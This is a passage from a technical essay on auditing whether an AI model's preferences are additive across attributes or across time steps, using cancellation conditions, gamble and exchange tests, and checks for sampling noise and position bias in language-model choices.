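With four or more levels per attribute, preferences can satisfy independence and double cancellation and still have no additive form. Timonin uses a longer condition, *triple cancellation*, which involves four levels of each attribute and has three premises instead of two. Even longer conditions exist, based on the same idea.

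To state them generally, the auditor writes down any list of choices, with the preferred plan on the left and the rejected plan on the right. Suppose every level of every attribute appears equally often on both sides. Under an additive form, the two sides must then have the same total value, so the plans on the left cannot all be strictly better. The three choices above make such a list:

| Preferred | Rejected |
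|---|---|
| 80%, 10 days | 60%, 5 days |
| 95%, 5 days | 80%, 2 days |
| 60%, 2 days | 95%, 10 days |

Each of the three coverage levels and each of the three delays appears once in each column. *Finite cancellation* requires that no list of this kind exists, whatever its length. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in 1959 and Scott in 1964 proposed an infinite list of such conditions for judgements about which events are more probable. Scott's method also covers additive value. A complete ranking of a finite set of outcomes has an additive form if and only if it satisfies all the conditions.

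The auditor does not have to check them one by one. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, describes the techniques for finite structures as basically a matter of solving finite sets of inequalities. A *linear program*, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, does this in four steps:

1. Give each level of each attribute an unknown value, and set the worst level of each attribute to zero.
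2. For every strict preference, require the preferred plan's total to exceed the other plan's total by at least 1. The unit is arbitrary, so any positive number would do.
3. For every indifference, require the totals to be equal.
4. Let the software search for values that satisfy all the requirements.

If the search succeeds, the auditor has an additive function that fits every choice. If it fails, the software can identify a set of choices that contradict each other and form a balanced list like the one above.

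The nine plans give four unknowns. Because the ranking is transitive, eight inequalities between neighbouring ranks are enough. Three of the eight (rank 3 over 2, 5 over 4, and 8 over 7) are the contradictory choices. A full ranking of the 1,024 plans would give 15 unknowns and at most 1,023 inequalities, which is still a small problem for a computer. But the program treats every recorded choice as exact, so a single mistaken answer can make it fail. If the answers are noisy, an auditor needs a statistical version of the test.

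### What a pass is worth

Passing double cancellation on a single 3-by-3 grid is weak evidence for an additive form. A system that prefers more coverage and less delay can rank the nine plans without ties in 42 ways. Only six of these rankings violate double cancellation, and the other 36 all have an additive form. A ranking drawn at random from the 42 would therefore pass six times out of seven.

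Larger grids make a lucky pass less likely, because they contain more places where a violation can appear. A 4-by-4 grid contains 16 3-by-3 grids, one for each way of choosing three levels of each attribute, and a 5-by-5 grid contains 100. The auditor can also choose levels where a violation seems most likely. If the team suspects that the assistant stops caring about speed when coverage is poor, the grid should include some very low levels of coverage.

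Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, make the same point about economists' tests of rational choice. A shopper whose ten grocery purchases are consistent may be rational, or ten purchases may be too few to reveal an inconsistency. They derive how many observations are enough to detect a departure from rational choice of a given size. Their result requires a limit on how sharply choices change with prices, which they acknowledge may be hard to determine in practice.

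Even when the additive form fits, choices on a small grid can be consistent with a wide range of values. Suppose the assistant had ranked 95% in ten days above 60% in two days, so that ranks 4 and 5 changed places. The additive values above would then fit all 36 choices, but so would many others. The rise from 60% to 80% could be worth anywhere from half to nearly all as much as the rise from 60% to 95%. The theorems' uniqueness results depend on solvability, which requires many intermediate levels. An auditor reporting rates of exchange from a coarse grid should therefore give the range that the choices allow. The same linear program can find this range by computing the smallest and largest possible values.

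### A form can pass for sure outcomes and fail for gambles

The tests so far use only choices between sure outcomes. Suppose an assistant values a feature by its total benefit *xy*, where *x* is the number of users it reaches, in thousands, and *y* is the benefit to each user. If *x* and *y* can each be 1 or 3, the four possible features have values of 1, 3, 3 and 9. The logarithms of these values are 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. They rank the features in the same order, and each is the sum of a term for *x* and a term for *y*. The assistant's choices between sure outcomes therefore pass every cancellation test.

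The auditor now offers two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average of *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 |
| Mixed | *x* = 1, *y* = 3 | *x* = 3, *y* = 1 | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 |

In both gambles, *x* has an even chance of being 1 or 3, and so does *y*. The gambles differ only in how the values of *x* and *y* are paired. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a system with an additive utility function would be indifferent between the gambles. This assistant prefers the matched gamble, so its utility function for gambles is not additive, although an additive function represents all its choices between sure outcomes.

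In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Fishburn defined additivity using such pairs of gambles and showed that indifference between the gambles in each pair yields the additive form. He noted that most procedures for rating people and products relied on additivity, often implicitly. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook made the condition a standard part of decision analysis.

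Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove a recent version of this result. In their setting, the attributes are the outcomes a person would have under each possible decision, including those not taken. If preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the utility function is additive exactly when the decision-maker ignores any correlation between these outcomes. The function is then unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

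One of their examples shows why the correlation might matter. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. The chance of avoiding rearrest before trial is 5/6 after release and 6/7 after bail. If an arrestee's outcomes under release and under bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6 in 42 arrestees and causes one for 5 in 42. A judge who gives a rearrest caused by bail twice the weight of one prevented would weigh 10 against 6 and choose release. If bail instead never causes a rearrest, but the overall rates are the same, it prevents one for 1 in 42 arrestees, and the same judge would choose bail. No additive utility function can reproduce this change of decision, because the rates for each option are the same in both cases.

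Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same arrestee, so the correlation is normally unknown. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof that additive functions are the only ones whose expected value can always be determined from data. This is a practical reason to assume additivity, but not evidence that a judge's values are additive.

A system can fail the gamble test because its values aren't additive or because it doesn't maximise expected utility, which the test also assumes. For example, an assistant with additive values that gives extra weight to the worst possible result would avoid the matched gamble, which could turn out badly on both attributes at once. The auditor can distinguish the two explanations by testing whether the system maximises expected utility on gambles over a single attribute, for example with choices like those in Allais's problem.

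### Why an interaction in a regression refutes little

A common shortcut for testing additivity is to fit a utility to each outcome and then run a regression with a term for the product of two attributes, called an *interaction*. If the utilities represent only choices between sure outcomes, an interaction clearly different from zero doesn't show that value is not additive, because the interaction can depend on the choice of scale. In the example of users and benefits, the interaction is the amount by which the best feature's value exceeds an additive prediction from the other three: 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. After taking logarithms, it is 2.20 − 1.10 − 1.10 + 0 = 0, though both sets of numbers represent the same choices between sure outcomes.

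With utilities fitted to pairwise choices, an interaction could likewise shrink or disappear under a different noise model. When outcomes are certain, an interaction refutes the additive form only if no change of scale can remove it. The cancellation conditions and the linear program test this, because they use only the order of the outcomes.

The interaction is more informative when the utilities come from choices between gambles, because those choices fix the utility scale except for its zero and unit. Half the interaction then equals the expected utility of the matched gamble minus that of the mixed gamble, here 4/2 = 5 − 3. An auditor who will use the function only for sure outcomes can accept the logarithmic sum. If the assistant's actions have uncertain results, the function also has to pass the gamble test.

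### Tests on purchases

Economists usually have records of purchases at different prices instead of choices between pairs. A purchase shows that the buyer liked the chosen bundle at least as well as every other bundle the buyer could afford. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains how such data can refute a narrow additive form, in which every good has the same term *u* and each extra unit adds no more value than the last. A buyer with these preferences never buys more of a more expensive good than of a cheaper one, so a single purchase with more of the more expensive good refutes the form.

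With several purchases, the test compares quantities across them. Each purchase introduces an unknown factor, the value to the buyer of an extra unit of money at the time. These factors cancel in any list of comparisons where each purchase appears as often on the left as on the right. If the left quantity is larger in every comparison on such a list, the product of the price ratios, left over right, must not exceed 1. The data fit the form if and only if every such list meets this condition.

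*A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2022) tests another special case, *u*(*x*) + *m*, where *m* is an amount of money. The fixed penalty per day has the same structure, with days in place of money. The form implies that adding the same amount of money to both options never changes a choice. Suppose someone would rather do six tasks for $8 than three tasks for $5. Under this form, avoiding the three extra tasks is worth at most $3 to this person. If the same person chooses three tasks for $18 over six for $23, avoiding the extra tasks is worth at least $5. No function of this form fits both choices, although other utility functions do.

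Castillo and Freer had 65 students choose from 20 menus, each with ten combinations of data-entry tasks and pay. They found that 77% of the students were consistent with some utility function, and that 86% of those were also consistent with the form *u*(*x*) + *m*. They counted a student as consistent only if they could reject random choice at the 5% level. This precaution matters because 11 students chose the same number of tasks every time, and such a student always passes the consistency test. A language model that always picks the same kind of option would also pass.

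### Why separability can be harder to test than additivity

Separability is a weaker assumption than additivity, but it can be harder to test. An example adapted from Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, shows where the difficulty comes from. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be four levels of coverage, and let *x* and *y* be two versions of the documentation. The assistant makes four choices:

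- (*a*, *x*) over (*b*, *y*), and (*b*, *x*) over (*a*, *y*);
- (*c*, *y*) over (*d*, *x*), and (*d*, *y*) over (*c*, *x*).

These choices contain no cycle, and the auditor has never compared *x* with *y* at the same coverage. If documentation is separable, one version must be at least as good as the other at every coverage. If that version is *y*, there is a cycle, because (*a*, *x*) is better than (*b*, *y*), which is at least as good as (*b*, *x*), which is better than (*a*, *y*), which is at least as good as (*a*, *x*). If it is *x*, the other two choices produce a cycle. The four choices therefore refute separability, but the auditor had to try both possible rankings of *x* and *y* to find out. With 30 unknown rankings that affect one another, there would be more than a billion combinations to try.

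Echenique's 2014 paper proves that deciding whether a set of purchases is consistent with separable preferences is *NP-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, so a shortcut that works in general is unlikely to exist.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as purchase data. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "P is true, or Q is false, or R is true", and solving it means finding truth values that satisfy all of them. For each variable, Echenique introduces two bundles that the purchases never compare directly, and uses their ranking to represent true or false. Separability forces this ranking to be the same wherever the two bundles appear. Each clause becomes a series of purchases that forms a cycle exactly when all three parts of the clause are false. A separable utility function therefore exists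 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock had proved a similar result in 2011, but it needed the number of goods to grow along with the number of purchases. Echenique's proof needs only nine goods, and the difficulty comes from the number of purchases. Economists do run such tests on smaller data sets. Gauthier and colleagues report that such tests use mixed-integer programming, which can become very slow as the data grow. They also show that accepting some risk of wrongly rejecting separability makes the computation easier.

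An auditor can still test separability in a small designed experiment. The theorem concerns the worst case in large data sets where someone else has determined which comparisons are missing. A shopper's records may never show how two bundles compare, but an auditor can ask the assistant to compare *x* with *y* at each level of coverage. Once the assistant has answered for the whole grid, the auditor can test independence just by checking whether the order of each attribute's levels stays the same across settings of the other attributes. With five attributes of four levels each, there are 6 pairs of levels to compare in each of 256 settings for each attribute, or 7,680 comparisons in all. The auditor could ask about a random sample of these and still have a good chance of finding a common violation.

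Additivity remains easy to test on pairwise choices even when some comparisons are missing, because the auditor can use the linear program to solve for numerical values without guessing the missing rankings. In the example with two versions of the documentation, adding the first two inequalities shows that *x* is worth more than *y*, and adding the last two shows the opposite, so no additive function fits these choices. If the program finds an additive function that fits all the choices, the separable form fits them too, since every additive function is separable. The auditor needs to test separability separately only if the additive form fails.

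## Testing whether value is a sum over time steps

The additive forms in the previous section add up the attributes of a single outcome. Reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards over time, normally valuing a *trajectory* (a sequence of states and actions) by its discounted return. Most methods for inferring rewards assume this form. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which proposes an alternative, notes the usual assumptions that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that whoever judges a trajectory adds up its rewards with equal weights.

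### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the reward function represents. On this reading, the hypothesis claims that such a sum can represent any preferences, which is false because some preferences can't be represented this way.

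Suppose a team wants one of its two reviewers, A and B, to check the code and the other to check the documentation, and doesn't mind who does which. A *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, would give each reviewer one number for the code and another for the documentation. Both mixed assignments (A then B, B then A) would need to have a higher total than both matched ones (A then A, B then B). That is impossible, because the two mixed assignments together contain the same four numbers as the two matched ones. Abel and colleagues published a counterexample of this kind in 2021.

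### What the axioms require

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out which preferences do have this form. They start from preferences over gambles on trajectories that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. These axioms alone give every trajectory its own utility, with no connection between trajectories that share steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then add *memorylessness*, which says that a preference between two futures starting in the same state does not depend on how the system got there. The utility of a step *t* followed by a continuation *c* must then have the form

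*u*(*t*, *c*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) × *u*(*c*),

where *m*(*t*) is a positive multiplier. So memorylessness is not enough for a plain sum.

For that, they need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Take two gambles:

- With probability *p*, the trajectory starts with τ₁ and continues with *L*. Otherwise the result is *N*.
- With probability *p*, the trajectory starts with τ₁ and continues with *M*. Otherwise the result is *K*.

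Under additivity, the system still prefers the same gamble when τ₁ is replaced in both gambles with another beginning, τ₂, that ends in the same state. Because *N* and *K* can differ, a better *K* can make up for a worse *M*. The axiom therefore requires the strength of the preference for *L* over *M* to stay the same, while memorylessness requires only that its direction stay the same. With additivity, every multiplier equals 1. A constant discount factor γ can still be represented as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the process ends after each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give inadequate results unless the system's preferences satisfy these axioms.

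Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, allow for discounting directly. Their axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, gives each possible step *t* a discount γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. Putting *t* in front of two histories, *A* and *B*, must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(*t*). In terms of choices, the system must be indifferent between these gambles:

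- *t* followed by *A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and *B* otherwise;
- *t* followed by *B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and *A* otherwise.

If γ(*t*) is 1, both gambles are even, and they differ only in which history *t* delays. To get the reward formula, let *B* be the empty history, with utility 0. Setting the two expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

*u*(*t*, *A*) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*A*),

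so the reward for a step is its utility as a history of length one. The *Markov Reward Theorem* of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy this axiom and those of expected utility if and only if some Markov reward and discount γ(*t*) represent them. A discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a lower constant gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 after some step means that nothing later counts.

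The theorem determines everything about the reward except its unit, which rules out potential shaping. But it assumes preferences between histories of every length, and an auditor who watches a system in one environment observes far fewer of these preferences.

Some preferences do not fit a sum of single-number rewards, for reasons unrelated to time. An assistant that would not accept any risk of losing data, however small, for any gain in speed violates the continuity axiom of expected utility. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that dropping this axiom can require a reward made of several numbers, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones are tied.

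### Exchanging the continuations

An auditor can test the constant-discount form without knowing any rewards or the discount factor. The test uses two first steps, *t*₁ and *t*₂, that take equally long and end in the same state, and two continuations, *c*₁ and *c*₂, that are possible from there. A fair coin decides each gamble:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *t*₁, then *c*₁ | *t*₂, then *c*₂ |
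| Exchanged | *t*₁, then *c*₂ | *t*₂, then *c*₁ |

Each first step appears once in each gamble, so its reward cancels. Under the formula of Bowling and colleagues, the expected utility of the original gamble minus that of the exchanged one is

½ × [γ(*t*₁) − γ(*t*₂)] × [*u*(*c*₁) − *u*(*c*₂)].

With a constant discount, the first bracket is zero, so the system must be indifferent. The continuations must differ clearly in value, because otherwise the second bracket is close to zero and almost any system passes the test.

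A discount that depends on the first step allows a preference between the two gambles. If γ(*t*₁) is 0.9, γ(*t*₂) is 0.5, and the continuations are worth 10 and 0, the original gamble is better by 2. A strict preference therefore refutes the constant discount but not the wider form. To test the wider form, the auditor measures how much better *c*₁ is than *c*₂ after each first step. The ratio of the two differences must equal γ(*t*₁)/γ(*t*₂), so it must be the same for every pair of continuations and cannot be negative. The team with two reviewers fails this test, because it prefers B for the documentation after A has checked the code, but prefers A after B has checked it.

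An assistant that is forced to choose between two gambles has to pick one even if it is indifferent. To test for indifference, the auditor can add a small benefit to one gamble, then repeat the choice with the same benefit added to the other gamble instead. An indifferent assistant picks whichever gamble has the benefit, while one that picks the same gamble both times probably prefers it.

When two work logs have equal total reward, a chooser that looks ahead may still prefer the one with the better end state. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that people's choices between short trajectories depended on the values of the start and end states even when the difference in summed reward was held fixed. The exchange test also avoids this problem, because the end state's value is part of the continuation's value and cancels with it, provided that each continuation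 ends in the same state after either first step.

People often fail tests of this kind. Suppose a job pays either $10,000 or $1 a day, and either one coin toss settles the pay for every day or a new toss settles it each morning. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses a lottery over these amounts to show that someone with time-additive preferences must be indifferent between the two arrangements, for the same reason as with the matched and mixed gambles over attributes. In an experiment by Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024), many participants were not indifferent and tended to avoid gambles in which good outcomes come together and bad outcomes come together. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* reports the same tendency on average, measured without assuming a particular utility function. These results may not hold for a language model, but they show that the assumption that value is a sum over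 time steps can fail even for ordinary choices about money.

### A backup that counts only once

Suppose an assistant values the first backup of a file at 1 and a second backup at 0. It acts for two time steps, without discounting, and at each step it can back up the file or wait. The auditor's state describes only the file's contents, which neither action changes, so backing up and waiting at the first step appear to lead to the same state.

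| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Back up, then wait: 1 | Wait, then back up: 1 | 1 |
| Exchanged | Back up twice: 1 | Wait twice: 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant prefers the original gamble, so no reward on this state with a constant discount represents its preferences. But a discount that depends on the step fits all four sequences, with γ = 0 after a backup and γ = 1 after waiting. This discount implies that nothing that happens after a backup matters to the assistant.

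A third continuation, sending a report, rules out this explanation because no single γ fits all the values. Suppose the assistant also values sending a report at 2, whether or not a backup exists. After a first backup, sending the report is still better than waiting by 2, which requires γ = 1, but making a second backup is no better than waiting, which requires γ = 0.

The auditor now includes in the state whether a backup exists. The reward is 1 for backing up when there is no backup, 2 for sending the report, and 0 for anything else. These rewards add up to the right value for every sequence. The original exchange is no longer a valid test, because backing up and waiting now end in different states.

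A valid test needs two first steps that both leave a backup behind. Say the assistant can store it on a server, worth 1, or in the cloud, worth 1.5, and then either send the report or make a second backup:

- Server then report (3), or cloud then second backup (1.5), averages 2.25.
- Server then second backup (1), or cloud then report (3.5), also averages 2.25.

The assistant is indifferent, so the sum passes on the larger state. The first failure came from an incomplete description of the situation.

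### Wrong form or wrong state

The fault is harder to locate when the missing fact concerns only the past. Suppose an assistant answers support tickets and values two days' work at the square root of the total number answered. It can answer 9 tickets or none on Monday, and 16 or none on Tuesday, whatever it did on Monday. An even gamble between answering 9 on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, or none on either day, has an average value of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. An even gamble between answering 9 on Monday only, or 16 on Tuesday only, averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The assistant prefers the second gamble, so its value for the two days can't be a sum of a value for each day.

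If the auditor recorded the running total, value could be written as a sum over time steps. Sixteen tickets on Tuesday would then earn a reward of 4 if the total before that day was zero and 2 if it was nine. The total describes the assistant's past work, whereas the backup was a fact about its current situation that the auditor overlooked. The current situation is the same whatever happened on Monday, but the value of Tuesday's work still differs, so the assistant's reward depends on history.

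The auditor can often tell the two cases apart by changing the present without changing the past. If someone deletes the backup and tells the assistant, an assistant that cares whether a backup exists will value making another at 1, while one that cares only about having made a backup once will value it at 0. The two assistants behave identically until the backup is deleted.

A third possibility is that the assistant does not maximise expected utility, which would also complicate the use of gambles over attributes. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per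 unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but an agent whose state omits the first number cannot do this.

Bowling and colleagues propose adding the missing information to the state. A reward on the larger state can make this policy the best one, but it cannot reproduce the agent's whole ranking of gambles, because a penalty on variance violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Reproducing the best policy is therefore weaker evidence that value is a sum over time steps than passing tests on other gambles.

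### When a larger state fits everything

If the state records the entire history, a sum can represent any preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that it causes:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*, *t*) − *u*(*h*).

When these differences are added along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and only the utility of the whole trajectory remains. The auditor therefore learns nothing from a successful fit about how value depends on time. The exchange test also becomes impossible, because two different first steps never lead to the same state.

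Smaller additions have the same effect, but less strongly. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states and removes some exchanges. Whether value is a sum can be tested only if different first steps still lead to the same state. The auditor should therefore name the extra fact, say which choices it predicts, and then test the sum on exchanges that were not used to select that fact.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, offers a principled limit on what to add. Two histories count as the same state if they meet three conditions:

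1. They end in the same physical situation.
2. The decision maker evaluates every continuation equally after both.
3. They remain equivalent after any common next step.

In the backup example, a history with one backup counts as the same as a history with five, but not as the same as a history with none, so the memory only needs to record whether any backup was made. Haskell proves that, under further conditions on the preferences, grouping histories in this way gives the smallest memory from which a decision maker can evaluate plans recursively, one step at a time. The recursion does not have to be a sum, so the exchange test is still needed after a small state has been found.

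Some methods learn the memory from data. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) fits rewards that depend on a hidden state, which accumulates information along the trajectory. This suits an auditor who wants predictions and does not know which facts affect the reward. But a hidden state that is flexible enough can store most of the history, so a good fit is weak evidence that the system values outcomes as a sum, over time steps, of rewards that depend on a simple state.

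### Delays, and aims with different time preferences

The exchange test does not check whether a system uses a constant discount factor. The continuations in both gambles start after the same delay, so any system that adds up rewards with weights that depend only on the delay passes. To check these weights, the auditor asks the system to choose between two continuations that start now, and then between the same two after an equal period of waiting. Memorylessness requires the system to choose the same continuation both times.

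Suppose a system divides the value of a payment by 1 + *n*, where *n* is the delay in months. This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. It values $1,000 now at 1,000 and $1,500 in a month at 750, so it takes the $1,000. If both delays are a year longer, the values are about 77 and 107, so it prefers the $1,500. A system with a constant discount factor would never switch.

Mazeika and colleagues offered language models $1,000 now or another amount 1 to 60 months later, and estimated the amount at which each model was indifferent. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and this kind of curve fitted larger models more accurately. The curve predicts that preferences can switch as both payments draw nearer, but these choices could not show that directly because one option was always immediate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), however, reports that most of the models it tested did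 not follow the regular pattern that discounting predicts when choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Both experiments compare single payments, so they test how delay affects value, not whether the value of several steps is the sum of their separate values.

A system can also switch because it combines aims with different discount factors, even if each aim on its own has an ordinary discounted reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns:

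| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent re-evaluates its plans each day, it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that each aim and their combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that today's preferences about tomorrow agree with tomorrow's, and that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every aim does. Then no rule that combines the aims into a Markov reward on the original state can meet these conditions for all possible discount factors. The problem disappears if all the aims share one discount factor.

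The solution is to make each aim's weight depend on history by multiplying it by that aim's own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The state needs to include only one extra number per aim, rather than the whole history.

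This matters for an auditor who starts recording in the middle of a task. An agent that has carried these weights forward for a month gives play almost no weight, while an agent on its first day chooses to play. If the state omits the weights, two agents with the same aims would appear to make opposite choices in the same situation, and no single Markov reward would explain both.

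## Testing a chooser that is noisy and sensitive to wording

The cancellation conditions and the exchange test treat every recorded preference as exact. But a language model may answer the same question differently from one sample to the next, and its answers can depend on the order of the options or the wording of the prompt. Some of the violations an auditor records will therefore result from sampling noise or the way the question was presented, rather than from the model's preferences.

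### Violations that the test itself produces

Suppose the assistant ranks three plans in a fixed order but chooses the higher-ranked plan in each pair only 60% of the time. If the auditor asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Coin tosses would form a cycle with probability 0.25, so one round of answers hardly distinguishes the assistant from a coin. With 20 answers per pair, the majority choices form a cycle 8.5% of the time, and with 101 answers per pair, about 2% of the time.

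Repeating a question does not remove position bias. Suppose an assistant has no preferences and always picks the plan listed first. In the nine-plan example, the auditor happens to list 80% coverage in ten days before 60% in five, 95% in five days before 80% in two, and 60% in two days before 95% in ten. The assistant then gives the three answers that refute every additive form, however often the auditor repeats the questions.

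| Source of the violation | How it arises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The less favoured plan wins by chance | Repeat the question, or read the label probabilities directly |
| Position bias | The plan listed first gets a bonus | Ask about every pair in both orders |
| Label preference | The plan marked "A" gets a bonus | Swap the labels separately from the order |
| Paraphrase | A phrase makes one attribute matter more | Repeat the whole test in several wordings |

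The usual way of swapping the order leaves "A" on the first option, so it cannot separate position from label. Suppose one plan leads by *v* in log odds, the first position adds *p*, and the label "A" adds *l*. Four prompts then give these leads:

- listed first and marked "A": *v* + *p* + *l*;
- listed second and marked "B": *v* − *p* − *l*;
- listed first and marked "B": *v* + *p* − *l*;
- listed second and marked "A": *v* − *p* + *l*.

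The first two prompts already average to *v*, so they are enough to remove both biases. The auditor needs the other two only to find out which bias is present.

Position bias can vary from pair to pair. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimated Qwen 3 8B's bonus for the option listed first at +0.30 logits on one set of questions, but the bonus averaged −0.99 logits on ten random sets from the same range. Asking about every pair in both orders is therefore safer than estimating a single bonus and subtracting it everywhere.

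Wording can change the fitted function itself. The same study asked models to choose between investment portfolios and fitted the utility μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the standard prompt and 0.00015 with a more compact one. If one portfolio has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 5% and 10%, the safer portfolio's utility is 1.4 higher under the first fitted function, while the riskier one's is 6.9 higher under the second. β varied much less for Gemma 4, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings. Collecting more answers to a single prompt would not have revealed this difference between the models.

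### Four checks before any test of form

Four checks show whether a model's answers are stable enough for a test of additivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* turns each into a score from 0 to 1:

- *Staying within the menu.* The score is the probability that the reply is one of the labels offered.
- *Equal treatment of identical options.* The auditor offers the same plan as both A and B. The score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), which is 1 for an even split, 0.5 for a 75–25 split and 0 if the model always picks the same label.
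- *Transitivity.* The auditor looks at triples in which *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*. The score is the share of them in which *x* also beats *z*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The auditor adds a third plan that is worse than both others on every attribute. This should not change the odds between the original two. If their log odds change by *D*, the score is 2/(1 + exp(|*D*|)), so a score of 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third.

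A model that fails the third check has no utility function, so it cannot have an additive one. A model that fails only the fourth may still rank the options in a stable order, but its choice frequencies do not measure fixed distances between them.

The study ran these checks on 12 models in June 2026. The portfolios had expected returns of 2 to 18% and standard deviations of 10 to 55%. The models answered with a single token, without reasoning first. The last two columns use log odds averaged over both orders.

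| Model | Within menu | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
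| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, so ignoring the figures does not explain the failures. Sampling noise cannot explain the low scores for identical options either. The Claude and GPT models answered each of these questions 20 times and scored 0.07 or less, while 20 tosses of a fair coin would score 0.82 on average.

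The study's appendix shows that position bias also occurs when the portfolios differ. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders, so that position decided the answer. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both attributes, but it happened in 14% of pairs with a trade-off and 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility. These results contradict the claim in the main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Tests of additivity depend on trade-offs, so they need the correction for order.

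Asking a model to explain itself before choosing did not remove the position bias. In four models, the bonus for position grew even relative to the fitted utility scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from the equivalent of 4.5 points of expected return to about 14.

*Sparks of Rationality* reports that models followed the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned before answering. The two findings may be compatible, because three of the four models in the portfolio comparison were ordinary instruction-tuned models told to explain their choices. The tests also differ. *Sparks of Rationality* checked for order effects by offering $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapping the options and counting a changed preference as a failure. Models could answer "Indifferent", which helps separate indifference from a habit of picking one position.

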